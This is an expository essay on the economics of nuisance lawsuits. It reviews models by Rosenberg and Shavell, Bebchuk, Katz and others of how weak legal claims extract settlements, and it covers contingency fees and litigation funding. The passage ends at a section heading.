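# Contingency Fees, Litigation Funding and Nuisance Lawsuits: The Economics of Threats That Cost the Threatener Nothing

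## What a threat costs and who pays for it

A nuisance suit is a lawsuit that a plaintiff brings to collect a settlement from a defendant who knows that the plaintiff is unwilling or unlikely to go to trial. Economists have studied such suits since the early 1980s. They are puzzling because the plaintiff threatens to go to trial even though doing so would leave the plaintiff worse off, and some defendants pay anyway.

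A plaintiff spends $25 (*f*) to file a claim for $1,000 (*w*) and offers to drop it for $180 (*s*). Both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial at 1 per cent (*p*). But a defendant who ignores the claim will lose the full $1,000, and a defence will cost $200 (*b*). Going through a trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 (*a*). These figures and symbols come from the founding model of the subject, *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985). The plaintiff is the threatener and the defendant the target, and the same roles appear in kidnapping, strikes and nuclear deterrence.

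### Three different costs

Making this threat costs $25. Carrying it out would cost $100 and bring in an average of $10, from a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000, for a net loss of $90. A threatener may also face punishment when the threat fails, but the plaintiff in this example can lose or drop the case without owing the defendant anything.

A threat can cost almost nothing to make. A plaintiff need not even file a lawsuit, since a letter that demands payment and mentions one may be enough. *A Theory of Pre-Litigation Settlement* (He, 2018) models this kind of bargaining, where anyone can make a demand for free and the target cannot tell whether a suit would follow. Other threats require equipment, such as the gun a robber has to own and show.

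American law can punish a failed lawsuit in several ways. *Nuisance Suits* (Rasmusen, 1996), a survey of the field, lists court sanctions for baseless filings, statutes that make some losers pay the winner's legal fees, and countersuits for malicious prosecution. Judges have often been reluctant to use these penalties. In one New York case that Rasmusen describes, an appeals court required an unhappy trial judge to impose sanctions, and the judge cut the sum from $58,550 to $1,000.

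Outside the courts, the usual punishment is retaliation. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between agents in general, describes a case in which Alice has a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Making the threat takes only a sentence. If Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, and is certain to press it if she presses hers, her cost of carrying out the threat rises from $500 to $2,500. Bob could instead adopt a policy of punishing the demand itself, in which case Alice would lose money even if she had been bluffing.

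### The price of being refused

If Bob pays, Alice keeps her $500, and if the defendant pays the $180, the plaintiff never spends the $100 on a trial. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) made this central to the theory of threats: a threat costs its maker something when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. One of the book's examples is a threat to sue for small damages at great expense, which may work if the target believes it. A threat that works can also be far larger than its purpose requires without costing more. Someone who threatens to blow up a room when a threat of tear gas would have been enough bears no extra cost as long as the others comply.

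Compliance is never certain, though, because the target may misread the threat, be unable to pay, or care less about the harm than the threatener supposed. Schelling therefore weighed the gain from success against the loss from failure, each by its probability, and the running example shows how much the loss from failure matters. Suppose the plaintiff is bound to go to trial whenever a target refuses. A payment then brings in $155 ($180 less the filing cost), and a refusal costs $115 (the filing cost plus the $90 expected loss at trial). Over many claims, this plaintiff makes money as long as fewer than about 57 per cent of targets refuse. A plaintiff who is free to drop the case after a refusal loses only the $25 filing cost, and can tolerate refusals from up to 86 per cent. The second plaintiff's threat is cheaper, but a target who knows the plaintiff can drop the case has less reason to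 pay.

### When a target should believe it

A threat is credible if the threatener would find it worthwhile to carry it out after the target refuses, or is bound to do so. One can check this by reasoning backward from the last decision, which is whether to carry out the threat once the target has refused. If the threatener would give up at that point, a target who knows this can refuse at the outset.

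The last decision in a lawsuit is whether to go to trial. The expected award is the chance of winning multiplied by the sum at stake, or *pw*, and trial is worthwhile when *pw* is at least as large as *a*. When *pw* is smaller, the plaintiff has what Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, and most later writers call a negative-expected-value claim.

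If both sides' trial costs fall due only at the trial, a plaintiff who would lose money by going to trial will drop the case when the target refuses to settle. The target then pays nothing, whether the defence would have cost $200 or $200,000. Rasmusen treats it as a common misconception to look only at how much a trial would hurt the target. In the example, that approach predicts a settlement of $60, halfway between the $210 that a trial would cost the defendant on average ($200 of defence and $10 of expected liability) and the plaintiff's expected return of −$90. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result for threats of every kind: a threatener who cannot make a binding commitment, and who would lose by carrying out the threat, cannot use it to extract money.

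An early model of litigation, published by I. P'ng in 1983, avoided the problem by assuming that defendants believe the plaintiff will go to trial. P'ng defended the assumption by arguing that nothing ever contradicts this belief, since defendants who hold it settle and the plaintiff's resolve is never tested. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, objected that the defendant in that model also knows a trial would not be in the plaintiff's interest, and so has no reason to expect one. The objection is a good one, and it rests on a distinction in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each party's plan is the best reply to the other's, but a plan can still include a threat that the party making it would not carry out. A sequential equilibrium, the stricter standard that Rosenberg and Shavell use, excludes such plans. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy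 of Conflict*, traces the development of these stricter standards to the problems of commitment and timing that Schelling raised.

Schelling was interested in how people make a threat credible when carrying it out would leave them worse off. A threatener can stake a reputation on following through. An insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private driver can, because it has to think about future accidents. A threatener can also sign a contract with a third party that makes backing down expensive, or hand the matter to an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat and bears none of the further costs. The independent prosecutors of the US federal system in the 1990s, whom Rasmusen's survey discusses to make another point, are close to a real case of this last device. They had no fixed budgets, and Rasmusen thought they had little incentive to drop cases they were unlikely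 to win.

Schelling would have kept the word "threat" for cases where the speaker would not otherwise want to carry out the act. He preferred "warning" when the speaker would want to do so anyway, as a householder would want to call the police on a trespasser. Writers on litigation mostly use "threat to sue" for both, and the difference is then whether the claim is worth taking to trial.

### Weak claims and small claims

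A claim can fail that test because it is unlikely to win or because the award is small compared with the cost of getting it. Rosenberg and Shavell give numerical examples of both, and of a claim that passes.

| Claim | Chance of winning (*p*) | Award (*w*) | Expected award (*pw*) | Plaintiff's cost of trial (*a*) | Expected value of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | $100 | −$90 |
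| Sound but small | 70% | $300 | $210 | $250 | −$40 |
| Sound and large enough | 70% | $1,000 | $700 | $250 | +$450 |

A plaintiff who is probably in the right but has only a small claim cannot credibly threaten a trial. Even a claim worth thousands of dollars can be too small. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, calculates that 20 hours of work by a lawyer who charges $250 an hour comes to $5,000, so someone certain to win $4,000 would do better not to sue.

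A threat to sue can benefit society even when the victim would lose money by carrying it out. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does $1,000 of harm, a suit costs the victim $3,000 and the injurer $2,000, and the injurer could cut the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by spending $10 on precautions. No victim will sue, so no injurer spends the $10, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution, and the expected total would fall to $70 ($10 plus 1 per cent of the $6,000 in harm and legal costs). Any rule that blocks all negative-expected-value claims will therefore block some beneficial ones, though Shavell says such suits are often, but not always, harmful.

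People also commonly make the opposite mistake of treating a long-shot suit as a nuisance suit. In a case that reached the California Supreme Court in 1983, a man sued a telephone company because its booth was hard to escape from as a drunk driver's car came towards him across a parking lot. Many people would call that a nuisance suit, but the court upheld his right to a jury trial. Rasmusen points out that a long shot at a large award can have a positive expected value. A plaintiff with such a claim means to go to trial, and his threat to do so is credible.

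### The course of a lawsuit, and who bears the cost

A civil suit in a US federal court begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which describes the harm and asks for a remedy, and serves a copy on the defendant. The court charges a filing fee but can waive it for a plaintiff who is unable to pay, according to the U.S. Courts. If the defendant doesn't answer in time, they face a default judgment, in which the plaintiff wins without a trial; the U.S. Department of Justice lists this as the next step after the complaint in its own civil cases. If the defendant answers, the two sides usually go through discovery, in which each must hand over information such as documents and the names of witnesses. Discovery can be expensive, and one side can run up the other's bill by asking for a lot of information. The parties may settle at any point, including before the complaint. Very few cases go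 to trial, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*.

The plaintiff does not always pay for these steps. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client recovers and gets nothing if the claim fails. Bebchuk and Klement (2009), in *Negative Expected-Value Suits*, list this arrangement as one of six reasons why a claim not worth taking to trial can still bring in a settlement.

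In third-party litigation funding, an outsider, often an investment firm, gives money to a litigant or law firm in return for a share of the recovery or a charge on it. When the funding is non-recourse, the funder is repaid only from the claim's proceeds, so the recipient owes the funder nothing if the claim fails.

Under the American rule each side pays its own lawyers whatever the outcome, while under the English rule the loser pays for both (Bebchuk and Chang, 1996, *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*). A plaintiff who took the $1,000 claim to trial under the English rule and lost would owe the defendant's $200 in legal costs on top of the $100 already spent.

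A "costless" threat may be costless to the client, to the lawyer, or to everyone on the threatening side. A contingency fee can relieve the client of the $100 trial cost, but the lawyer then does the work for a share of an expected $10. Outside funding can pay the lawyer as well, in which case the investor stands to lose. In both arrangements, the threatening side as a whole still expects to lose $90 by going to trial. A threat costs nobody anything only if the work itself is free. Rasmusen mentions a company with a salaried lawyer, whose time costs the company nothing extra, though only if the lawyer has nothing else to do. A plaintiff who sues without a lawyer also has almost no costs if the court has waived the fee and the plaintiff has time to spare.

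Whether the target should believe the threat depends on who decides whether to go to trial and what that person would lose by it. A client who pays nothing and has the final say would go ahead for even a 1 per cent chance of winning, but a lawyer who is paying for the work and is free to withdraw would not. Schelling's ideal arrangement relieved the agent of the further costs, whereas a contingency fee relieves the client and leaves those costs with the lawyer, who is the agent.

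## How a claim not worth trying can still earn a settlement

The $1,000 claim in the running example is worth $10 at trial and would cost the plaintiff $100 to try, so the plaintiff should drop it if the defendant refuses to pay. That reasoning assumes refusing costs the defendant nothing, the defendant knows how weak the claim is, and the plaintiff has to commit the whole $100 at once. Economists have explained nuisance settlements by relaxing these assumptions one at a time.

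### When the defendant has to spend first

Rosenberg and Shavell changed the order in which the two sides spend their money. In their game the plaintiff pays *f* to file a claim and demands *s* to drop it. The defendant can pay, ignore the claim and lose *w* by default judgment, or reject the demand and spend *b* preparing a defence. The plaintiff has to choose between withdrawing and spending *a* on a trial only after the defendant has paid for a defence. Both sides know all the figures.

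If the defendant has prepared a defence, the plaintiff withdraws, because going to trial would lose the plaintiff another $90. A defendant who receives the demand for $180 can foresee this and compare the options.

| Defendant's choice | What follows | Cost to the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the demand | The case ends | $180 |
| Ignore the claim | The plaintiff wins by default | $1,000 |
| Prepare a defence | The plaintiff withdraws | $200 |

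Paying is the defendant's cheapest option, even though the defendant would certainly win by defending. The defendant pays because of the risk of a default judgment rather than the threat of a trial, since the plaintiff can get a default judgment at no further expense.

Any demand up to $200 would have worked equally well. If the claim were for only $50, though, the defendant would sooner lose by default than spend $200 on a defence, and so would pay at most $50. The nuisance value is therefore whichever is smaller, the cost of the defence or the sum at stake, written min(*b*, *w*). A plaintiff who asks for more than that meets a refusal and gains nothing by it. One who asks for exactly that much ends up with min(*b*, *w*) − *f*, so filing is profitable whenever

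*f* < min(*b*, *w*).

In the example $25 is far below $200, and a plaintiff who demanded the full $200 would clear $175 instead of $155.

This condition does not include *p*, the chance of winning. The sound but small claim from the earlier table, with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300, also settles for up to $200, because the defence costs the same. That is close to its expected award of $210, but twenty times the expected award of the weak claim. Suing for more doesn't raise the settlement either, as long as a trial would still lose money. With a 1 per cent chance of winning, a plaintiff who sues for $5,000 gets the same $200 as one who sues for $1,000.

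The merits start to affect the settlement once the plaintiff would be willing to go to trial. The defendant then faces the expected award as well as the cost of the defence, so the settlement rises to min(*b* + *pw*, *w*), which is $900 for the sound claim worth $1,000. In the running example, the plaintiff becomes willing at a 10 per cent chance of winning, where the expected award just covers the $100 cost of trial. A claim with a 9 per cent chance settles for $200, and one with a 10 per cent chance settles for $300.

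The plaintiff may not have to file. If the defendant knows that filing would be worthwhile for the plaintiff, a demand made beforehand can bring in the same settlement less the filing cost, which is $175 here. The plaintiff is no worse off than if it had filed and settled, and neither side has spent anything on the dispute.

To show that the game was realistic, Rosenberg and Shavell noted that filing a civil suit in Massachusetts cost $55 in state court and $60 in federal court at the time, apart from the lawyer's work. Courts threw out only plainly frivolous claims and did not normally look into the merits of a claim that nobody contested. A defendant could ask for an early dismissal fairly cheaply, but a skilled lawyer could draft a complaint that would survive the request. The next step, a motion for judgment without a trial, required evidence that was often expensive to gather. The argument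 also holds without a literal default judgment, as long as the plaintiff is very likely to win unless the defendant spends a good deal more than the plaintiff has.

Bebchuk accepted the logic but doubted that it applied widely, because in many cases the defendant spends very little before the plaintiff must spend too. Bone's *Modeling Frivolous Suits* made the same objection in more detail. A defendant who knows the facts can file an answer that simply denies the claims, and the plaintiff must then pay for the next move. On this view, the relevant *b* is the cost of filing an answer rather than of a whole defence.

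Bone also pointed out that the plaintiff in the model sets the settlement amount and so keeps everything the defendant saves by settling. If a claim costs $500 to file and $1,000 to answer, and the two sides bargain as equals, they settle for about $500, which only covers the plaintiff's filing cost. In the running example, an equal split would reduce the settlement to $100, and filing would still be worthwhile. But if the defendant has to spend only $30 of the $200 before the plaintiff must spend more, an equal split yields $15, and the plaintiff would not pay $25 to file.

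These objections don't refute the argument, but they do imply smaller settlements. The mechanism should matter most where even a first response is expensive, as when the defendant must hire experts or search years of records to give a useful answer. A defendant who faces many similar suits is in a stronger position, because one investigation can serve for all of them. Rosenberg and Shavell imagined 1,000 suits that share $20,000 of preparation and need $50 of separate work each. The defence then costs $70 a suit, and no plaintiff can get more than that. Such a defendant might also fight a few suits to earn a reputation for toughness. Under the English rule, the nuisance value in this model is zero, because a defendant who defends and wins recovers the cost of the defence.

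### When the defendant cannot tell weak claims from strong ones

In the game above, everyone knows that the claim is weak, but in practice often only the plaintiff does. An injured person knows better than the defendant how badly the injury hurts, how much the lawyer is charging, and how much time and worry a trial would involve. A defendant who refuses to pay therefore can't be sure whether the plaintiff will drop the claim or take it to an expensive trial.

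Bebchuk's 1987 model, published in a journal in 1988, shows how a defendant should choose an offer under this kind of uncertainty. In the model, filing is free and the defendant makes one offer, which may be zero. The plaintiff can accept the offer or go to trial, and a plaintiff offered nothing can also drop the case. A plaintiff accepts any offer at least as large as the expected award minus the plaintiff's trial cost. Plaintiffs who expect to lose money at trial therefore accept any positive offer and drop the case if offered nothing. A plaintiff with a strong claim might want to prove its strength, but Bebchuk assumes that doing so is too expensive or would reveal too much before the trial.

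Now suppose the defendant considers raising the offer by one dollar. The extra dollar is wasted on every plaintiff who would have accepted the lower offer anyway. In return, the defendant avoids a trial with the few plaintiffs for whom the extra dollar makes the difference. Settling with one of them saves the trial costs of both sides, *a* + *b*. The defendant's own saving is *b*, and the plaintiff's saving goes to the defendant too, because this plaintiff accepts an offer that is smaller than the expected award by exactly *a*. If *F*(*s*) is the share of plaintiffs who would accept an offer of *s*, and *F*′(*s*) the rate at which that share grows, the best positive offer satisfies

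*F*(*s*) = (*a* + *b*) × *F*′(*s*).

Suppose, as in the running example, that a trial costs each plaintiff $100 and the defendant $200. Suppose also that 10 per cent of suits are weak, and that a trial is worth between $0 and $1,000 to plaintiffs with sound claims, with every value equally likely. Raising the offer by a dollar then persuades another 0.09 per cent of plaintiffs to settle. Each of those settlements saves the defendant $300, the two sides' combined trial costs, so the extra dollar saves an average of 27 cents per suit. The first dollar costs an average of only 10 cents per suit, because only the weak plaintiffs would have settled for nothing. Each further dollar costs more, because more plaintiffs would have accepted the lower offer anyway, and the cost reaches 27 cents at an offer of $189. Repeating the calculation for other shares of weak suits gives these results.

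| Weak claims among all suits | Best offer | Sound claimants who settle | Sound claimants who go to trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | 30% | 70% |
| 10% | $189 | 19% | 81% |
| 20% | $50 | 5% | 95% |
| 25% | No offer | 0% | 100% |

When weak suits are fairly rare, the plaintiff with the 1 per cent claim can pass as a sound claimant and collect $189. As weak suits become more common, the defendant offers less, because more of each extra dollar goes to plaintiffs who would have dropped the case for nothing, and a better offer would keep a smaller share of plaintiffs out of court. With these figures, the defendant stops making offers once about 23 per cent of suits are weak.

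Weak claims therefore hurt people with sound claims. A claimant whose trial is worth $150 would settle for $300 if no suits were weak, but gets $189 when a tenth of suits are weak. A claimant whose trial is worth $250 no longer settles, and the two sides spend $300 on a trial they would otherwise have avoided. Bebchuk suggested that rules that let a defendant learn more about the claim, such as discovery, make bluffing harder and help sound claims settle.

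Bebchuk's model takes the share of weak suits as given. *The effect of frivolous lawsuits on the settlement of litigation* (Katz, 1990) lets the holders of worthless claims decide whether to file. Bone illustrates Katz's model with John, a customer who trips over his own shoelaces in Mary's grocery shop and breaks his elbow. Nobody saw him fall, and he could say he slipped on a nearby puddle. He won't lie under oath, so he will never go to trial. Mary knows that customers with genuine claims win 80 per cent of the time and are awarded $50,000. Filing costs $1,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000.

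A genuine claimant expects to net $30,000 from a trial, which costs Mary $50,000 on average. She should offer either $30,000 or nothing, because only bluffers would accept a sum in between, and they would drop their suits if offered nothing. Offering everyone $30,000 costs her that much per suit, while refusing everyone costs her $50,000 per genuine suit and nothing per false one. Refusing is therefore cheaper when fewer than 60 per cent of suits are genuine.

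If false claimants make up less than 40 per cent of the people who could sue, Mary pays everyone and all the false claimants file. John gets the $30,000 meant for someone with a real case. That is far more than the cost of answering a complaint, so Bone thinks private information explains more of the problem than defence costs do.

With more potential false claimants than that, neither side can stick to one course. If all of them sued, Mary would refuse everyone and they would lose their filing costs. If none did, she would go back to paying everyone, and filing would be profitable again. The result is a balance in which some of them sue and Mary sometimes pays. Suppose half of the potential claims are false. Two-thirds of the false claimants file, so 60 per cent of the suits are genuine, the share at which Mary is indifferent between paying and refusing. She offers $30,000 in one suit out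 of 30, so that a false claimant's average return equals the $1,000 filing cost. About 97 per cent of the genuine claims go to trial.

The false claimants make no profit on average in this balance, and the genuine claimants expect $30,000 whether they settle or not. Mary bears the loss, because she pays $50,000 on average for a genuine claim that goes to trial and could have settled it for $30,000 if she had been able to tell it was genuine. In Katz's model, if the filing cost doubles to $2,000, Mary must make offers twice as often to keep the balance, so more claims settle, and the same two-thirds of false claimants still file.

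A groundless claim can win a settlement this way only if the plaintiff knows it is groundless and the defendant doesn't. Bone built another model in which the defendant is the one who knows, as a doctor might know whether the treatment was careless. The patient can find out before suing by paying for an investigation. In one version, half of the potential claims are groundless, the investigation costs $2,000 and the other figures are similar to Mary's. Patients skip the investigation 40 per cent of the time and sue anyway, so 40 per cent of the groundless claims reach the court. None of them earns a settlement, because the doctor knows they are groundless and always refuses to settle.

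An experiment gives some reason to doubt the predictions about trials. In *Litigation with negative expected value suits*, Deck, Pecorino and Solomon (2024) had people play a related laboratory game in which a plaintiff's demand could reveal the strength of the claim. In theory, adding plaintiffs who would lose money at trial makes demands less informative and leads to more disputes, but the number of disputes did not rise. When the rational choice was always to drop a losing suit, plaintiffs did so only three-quarters of the time.

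That second finding affects how much a defendant should pay to settle. According to Rasmusen, if a plaintiff might be irrational enough to go to trial, the defendant should pay up to the chance of a trial multiplied by what the trial would cost the defendant. In the running example, a trial would cost the defendant $210 on average. If a quarter of such plaintiffs go through with it, refusing to settle costs $52.50 on average, so a demand for $50 is worth paying even if the defence costs nothing until the trial begins. Laboratory subjects may well be more stubborn than plaintiffs with lawyers to advise them, but with a filing cost of $25, a 12 per cent chance of a trial is enough for the suit to break even.

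### When the costs come in stages

Bebchuk's 1996 theory is that a plaintiff can gain from paying for a lawsuit in instalments, even if both sides know everything and must spend at the same time. His example has an expected award of $100 and costs of $140 for each side. If the plaintiff had to commit the full $140 at once, they would expect to lose $40 by going to trial, so the defendant would offer nothing.

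Now suppose the costs are split into two stages of $70, with a chance to settle before each. In *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, Grundfest and Huang (2006) work through the example backward from the end.

1. Before the second stage, the first $70 has gone and no decision can bring it back. Spending another $70 to get $100 leaves the plaintiff $30 ahead, so the threat to continue is credible. The plaintiff will accept anything above $30. The defendant, who faces a $100 award and $70 of costs, will pay anything below $170. If they split the difference, they settle for $100.
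2. Before the first stage, both sides can see that settlement coming. The plaintiff would spend $70 to reach a payment of $100, which is again a gain of $30 and again credible. The defendant would spend $70 and then pay $100. The range is the same, $30 to $170, and they settle for $100 at once.

The plaintiff collects the full expected award without spending anything on litigation, even though the claim would lose money at trial. The total cost hardly matters. If each side's costs were $900, split into ten stages of $90, the plaintiff would still spend less at each stage than the $100 it could expect at the next, and the case would still settle for $100. Rasmusen compares this to the dollar auction, a game in which people bid for a dollar and the losing bidder also has to pay. Each further bid looks worthwhile because the earlier ones can't be recovered, even though the bidders lose money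 overall.

The running claim is a harder case because its expected award is only $10. If the trial has two stages that each cost the plaintiff $50, the threat fails, because the plaintiff would not spend the last $50 to get $10. If it has eleven equal stages, the plaintiff spends about $9 on each and the defendant about $18, so the last stage is worth paying for. Splitting the difference at that stage gives a settlement of about $14.50. Each earlier stage adds about $4.50, because settling saves the defendant more than it saves the plaintiff, and the settlement at the start is $60. Ignoring credibility and splitting the difference over the whole trial also gives $60. Rasmusen called that approach a misconception, but its result is correct when the trial is divided into fine enough stages.

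Lawsuits do not divide into such convenient stages. Most very weak claims will reach at least one stage that costs more than the claim is worth, and Bone argues that the prospect of an early judgment for the defendant makes this problem worse. The theory fits sound claims with high costs better than frivolous ones. Bebchuk himself emphasised that it explains why threats are credible in many disputes over small sums.

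*On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk 1996) shows that the plaintiff does better when most of the defendant's costs come later than when the defendant has to spend first, as in the Rosenberg and Shavell game. In the $100 example, suppose the plaintiff spends the whole $140 before the defendant spends anything. The plaintiff can then go to trial for free and expects $100, while the defendant faces $240 in all, so they would split the difference and settle for $170. Because $170 is more than the $140 the plaintiff must spend to reach that point, the threat is credible from the beginning, and the case settles immediately for $100. If the defendant has to spend the $140 first, the plaintiff still has $140 of its own to spend, so the threat of trial is empty. The plaintiff can then only offer to spare the defendant the $140, and an equal split brings in $70.

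So far nobody has learned anything between the stages, but Grundfest and Huang also consider a court ruling that arrives halfway through. Suppose the ruling is equally likely to make the $100 claim worth $180 or $20. The plaintiff will settle for $180 after a good ruling and drop the case after a bad one. The average is $90, so the suit settles for $90 at the start instead of $100. If the ruling instead makes the claim worth $135 or $65, the plaintiff still drops it after a bad ruling, since $65 does not cover the remaining $70 in costs. The average is then $67.50, less than the $70 needed to reach the ruling, so the suit is worth nothing. A wider gap between the two outcomes raises the value again, because the plaintiff collects more after a good ruling and can still drop the case after a bad one. A lawsuit can therefore be worth starting because its outcome is uncertain, much like a speculative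 research project.

### Does the staged threat survive a counter-offer?

The $100 settlement depends on the parties splitting the difference. In Bebchuk's model this happens because each side has an even chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Before the second stage, the plaintiff would demand $170 and the defendant would offer $30, which average $100. Schwartz and Wickelgren object in *Advantage Defendant* (2007) that in real bargaining a plaintiff who makes a demand has to wait for the defendant's reply, which can be a counteroffer.

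Suppose the plaintiff demands $100 before the second stage and the defendant offers $30. The plaintiff would also get $30 from a trial after costs, so going to trial gains nothing, and accepting $31 would be strictly better. The plaintiff can refuse and demand $100 again, but the defendant can repeat the $30 offer. While that offer stands, the threat to go to trial is not credible, and the defendant has no reason to offer more.

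The plaintiff knows that the second stage will bring only $30, so he will not spend $70 to reach it. The threat is therefore not credible, however many stages there are. Each dollar the plaintiff spends raises the settlement by one dollar, so the spending never makes a profit. Schwartz and Wickelgren are applying a general result in bargaining theory that someone whose only power is to walk away from the talks can get no more than walking away is worth.

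The defendant, they argue, can use the same trick. Suppose a claim is worth $200, and a possible defence would cut it to $100 at a cost of $140 to each side. Mounting that defence in one go would cost the defendant more than it saves. But if it is split into two stages, each costing each side $70, the defendant would pay for the last stage to save $100. The plaintiff, left with a $100 claim and $70 of costs, would settle for $30. Expecting this, the defendant is willing to pay for the first stage as well. The plaintiff would have to spend $70 to reach a $30 settlement, so gives up and gets nothing. The defendant has the advantage because its spending makes the plaintiff's claim less valuable, whereas the plaintiff's spending only changes who has already paid.

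Which side is right depends largely on who loses by waiting. Schwartz and Wickelgren assume that talks can go on indefinitely and that delay costs the defendant nothing. If a court date forces both sides to spend their next $70 on Monday, whoever makes the last offer on Sunday night has the power that Bebchuk gave to each side half the time. A company that needs to end a lawsuit before a sale or a share offering also loses by waiting. Without such pressure, the counter-offer seems a good answer to the staged threat. It is a weaker answer to the kind of plaintiff Rosenberg and Shavell describe, because the defendant must then answer the complaint by a deadline.

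Later work supports the idea that the two sides are in different positions. Hubbard (2016), in *Sinking Costs to Force or Deter Settlement*, built a model that includes several earlier ones as special cases, and found that plaintiffs and defendants differ sharply in what they can achieve by spending early on lawyers' retainers or detailed pleadings. Hubbard (2018), in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, showed that a defendant may do best by stalling until the plaintiff files, even when both sides have full information and settle once the suit is filed, so a plaintiff who cannot afford to file gets nothing from such a defendant.

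Klement (2000), in *Threats to Sue and Cost Divisibility Under Asymmetric Information*, also challenges the staged threat. Bebchuk's plaintiff settles before spending anything because the defendant knows no more than the plaintiff does. Klement instead supposes that the defendant has private information about liability and can signal a strong case by refusing to settle. The plaintiff must then always pay for some of the litigation before settling. If the total costs are large enough, the suit is not worth starting, however finely they are divided. Staging helps the plaintiff less when the defendant knows much more than the plaintiff. It also helps less under negligence rules than under strict liability, where the possible judgments vary less.

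### What each mechanism needs, and whose costs drive it

The three mechanisms put a price on the same $1,000 claim, with its 1 per cent chance of winning, in quite different ways.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Cost it relies on | What the claim earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant spends first | A default judgment, or something close to it, against a defendant who does nothing | The defence cost due before the plaintiff must spend again | Up to $200 |
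| The defendant cannot tell claims apart | Enough sound claimants who would really go to trial | Both sides' costs of trying the sound claims | $189 if a tenth of suits are weak, nothing above about 23% (with the figures used above) |
| Costs come in stages | Steps cheap enough to be worth taking, and a share of the savings in bargaining | At each step, the defendant's costs still to come and the plaintiff's costs already paid | $60 in eleven equal stages with an equal split, nothing if the defendant can hold out with counter-offers |

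Whether raising the plaintiff's costs stops such suits depends on how the threat works. Raising the $100 cost of trial does not deter a plaintiff who relies on the defendant having to spend first, since that plaintiff never meant to pay it. With the other figures unchanged, a threat that relies on stages fails once trial costs the plaintiff more than about $220, however many stages there are. If the defendant cannot tell the plaintiff from claimants with sound cases, a higher trial cost can help the plaintiff, because the defendant then has more to gain from settling with the sound claimants and raises the offer to everyone.

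A filing fee above $200 would stop Rosenberg and Shavell's plaintiff, but it would also keep out the person with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300. In Katz's model, when false claimants are common, raising the fee does not reduce the number who file.

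## Contingency fees and the client who pays nothing for a trial

Many models of nuisance suits treat the plaintiff and the plaintiff's lawyer as one party. Sichelman (2008), in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, counts this among the faults of a later paper by Rosenberg and Shavell, because a contingency fee gives the client and the lawyer different interests. The client keeps most of any award, while the lawyer does all the work for a trial and usually pays the expenses too.

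Emons and Fluet (2013) report that 92 to 98 per cent of individual plaintiffs in American tort and contract cases hire a lawyer on contingency, while more than nine in ten defendants pay by the hour. According to *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, 2023), the lawyer usually takes 33 to 40 per cent of the recovery. The lawyer also advances court fees and the cost of expert witnesses, who charge several hundred dollars an hour, or an average of $1,400 an hour for hand surgeons.

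### Why the defendant offers more

Bebchuk and Guzman's *How Would You Like to Pay for That?* (1996) analyzes how contingency fees affect settlement talks. In its example, a trial would bring the plaintiff $1,000 on average. The lawyer spends 50 hours preparing the case and would spend another 250 on a trial, with each hour worth $1. After the preparation, the defendant makes a single offer, and the case goes to trial if the plaintiff rejects it.

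A client who pays by the hour would spend $250 on the trial and be left with $750. The defendant knows this and offers $750, which the client accepts. A client on contingency gives the lawyer the same percentage of a settlement as of a judgment, so a trial costs this client nothing extra and the client will refuse anything below $1,000. The defendant offers that amount to avoid the cost of a defence.

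Bebchuk and Guzman assume that lawyers compete until their fees just cover the work they expect to do. Since the case settles after 50 hours, the lawyer earns $50 under either arrangement. The client on contingency pays this as 5 per cent of a $1,000 settlement and keeps $950, while the client who pays by the hour ends up with $700.

The client's gain depends heavily on competition among lawyers. The defendant offers $1,000 whatever the lawyer's percentage. At the usual one-third, the client would keep only $667 and would have done better to pay by the hour, even though the defendant would then have paid less. On these figures, a lawyer certain to go to trial would need only 30 per cent. Scholars have long disagreed about whether the market for contingency fees is competitive. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026) examine the question in a new empirical study, *Competition and Contingency Fees*,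 at a time when reformers want to cap the fees.

In the general version of the model, either side may be the one to make the final offer. If *q* is the chance that the defendant makes it, the average settlement is

*pw* + (1 − *q*)*b* − *qa* when the client pays by the hour, and

*pw* + (1 − *q*)*b* when the client is on contingency.

The difference is *qa*, the plaintiff's trial cost multiplied by the chance that the defendant makes the offer. Whoever makes a final offer can keep everything the other side would save by avoiding a trial. A client on contingency saves nothing by settling, so the defendant has no such savings to keep. If each side is equally likely to make the offer in the $1,000 example, the contingency fee raises the average settlement by $125.

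A defendant could gain in the same way by promising a lawyer a share of whatever the lawyer saved against an agreed figure. If both sides had such arrangements, the case would settle for $1,000. Hardly any defendants pay their lawyers this way, which suggests that bargaining power is not the main reason for contingency fees, and Bebchuk and Guzman did not say it was. A simpler reason is that many injured people cannot pay a lawyer any other way.

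A contingency fee matters more when the claim is weak. In the running example, if both sides' trial costs fall due only at trial, a plaintiff who would have to pay $100 to pursue an expected award of $10 gets nothing. A client on contingency would not pay that $100, so would be willing to go to trial. If each side is equally likely to make the final offer, the client's claim settles for an average of $110, which is the $10 expected award plus half of the defendant's $200 trial cost.

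To get these results, Bebchuk and Guzman assume that the client decides whether to settle, that the lawyer's percentage is the same at settlement and at trial, and that the lawyer will never renegotiate with the client to avoid a trial.

### When the lawyer decides

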